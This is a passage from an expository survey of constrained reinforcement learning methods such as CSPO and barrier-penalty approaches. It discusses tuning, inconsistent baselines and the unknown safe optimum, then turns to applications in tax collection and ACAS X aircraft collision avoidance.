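CSPO instead estimates how steeply the expected cost falls as the policy's parameters change, and applies a larger correction where the slope is gentle. If the cost is 2 units too high and falls by 4 for each unit of change in the parameters, a change of 0.5 is enough. If the cost falls by only 0.5 per unit, the change has to be 4. On the Humanoid task, CSPO's policies returned to safety in an average of 2.3 rounds of training where the slope was gentle and 6.2 where it was steep.

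Other methods penalise cost before the policy reaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic barrier, which gives cost an effective weight of 1/(τm) when it is m below the limit. With τ = 10, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 1, 1 at a margin of 0.1, and 10 at a margin of 0.01, where it stops rising. A larger τ lets the policy get closer to the limit but makes the weight rise more abruptly.

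Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also increase the penalty weight smoothly as the policy approaches the limit, up to a fixed maximum. Their proof that the method solves the original problem requires this maximum to be at least the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which the designer does not know in advance.

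### Tuning and the missing optimum

All of these methods need tuning, so it is hard to separate the quality of a method from that of its tuning. CSPO has a parameter for how aggressively it corrects violations, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for velocity tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks. They also offer an automatic rule that raises this parameter when violations are large. SGPC appears less sensitive to its settings, as its results stayed similar when Liu and colleagues varied the size of the random changes by a factor of 25.

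Results for older methods vary a lot between papers. For example, CPO's average return on CarGoal is 26.7 in tests by Belouadah and colleagues, 12.7 in tests by Hao and colleagues, and 12.1 in tests by Liu and colleagues. The papers may have used different training lengths or versions of the task, and Liu and colleagues point out that CPO was still improving when their tests ended. A new method can therefore look much better than CPO in one paper and barely better in another.

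The papers also use different measures of safety. Hao and colleagues report the share of episodes with a violation, which on CarGoal was 0.48 per cent for CCPO and 46.89 per cent for CPO. But CPO is designed to limit average cost, and a high share of episodes with violations does not show that it failed to do so.

Nobody knows the highest return that a safe policy could achieve on these tasks. The experiments can measure how often a policy breaks the limit and whether its return is higher than another policy's, but not how far it is from the optimum. The best return found within the limit is only a lower bound on what is possible. CSPO achieved a return of 27.1 on CarGoal, the highest of any method in its comparison that met the limit, while one of Moghimi and Ávila Pires's variants achieved 36.8 on CarGoal1, also within the limit on average. If the two tasks are the same, CSPO was at least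 26 per cent below the optimum, and both policies could still be far from it.

### Collecting taxes

In 2010, Abe and co-authors described a system based on constrained reinforcement learning for collecting overdue taxes in New York State. The state is what the tax office knows about a taxpayer, the actions include sending a letter or making a phone call, and the reward is the money collected. Staff have limited time, so the best action for one taxpayer depends on how much work the others need. A penalty on staff time can coordinate these decisions, as a penalty on charge does for the robot's decisions on separate branches.

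In tax collection, going over a staff budget usually causes delay rather than physical harm, so a limit on the average is much easier to accept than it would be for a robot among pedestrians. Success in tax collection is therefore weak evidence that the same methods are safe elsewhere.

Revenue growth can also be a misleading measure of a new system's effect. If collections usually grow by 3 per cent a year and grow by 10 per cent in the year after a new system starts, the extra 7 points may be due to the system, a stronger economy or a change in the law. Assigning similar cases at random to the old and new systems would give a much better estimate of the improvement, but it would only compare the new policy with the old one. To estimate how much more it could collect, the office would need an upper bound on the value of every feasible policy, such as the one from approximate linear programming.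 That bound would be only as reliable as the model used to compute it.

### Avoiding collisions between aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and advise them how to avoid it, for example by climbing or descending. Its designers model an encounter between aircraft as an MDP, with a large penalty for a near-collision and smaller ones for disruptive advice. They then use dynamic programming to compute in advance the best advice for each situation. The designers adjust the penalties until the system's behaviour in simulation is acceptable.

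The penalties work like Lagrange multipliers that people choose by hand. Suppose the only penalties are for near-collisions and alerts, and a policy has the lowest total penalty in the model. Any other policy with fewer expected alerts must then have more expected near-collisions, because otherwise its total penalty would be lower. The tuned policy is therefore optimal for a limit equal to its own expected number of near-collisions, even if nobody set that limit beforehand. Approximations in the table weaken this guarantee, and it applies only to the model, while real pilots and aircraft may behave differently.

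Field experience can reveal errors in the model, such as pilots who respond late or alerts they find unnecessary. It is much less useful for confirming a very low accident rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that collisions occur less than once in 10 million flight hours, an operator would need about 30 million hours without one. Designers therefore must rely heavily on simulation. It can cover many more dangerous encounters than real flights do, but its results will reflect any mistakes in the assumptions about how those encounters unfold.
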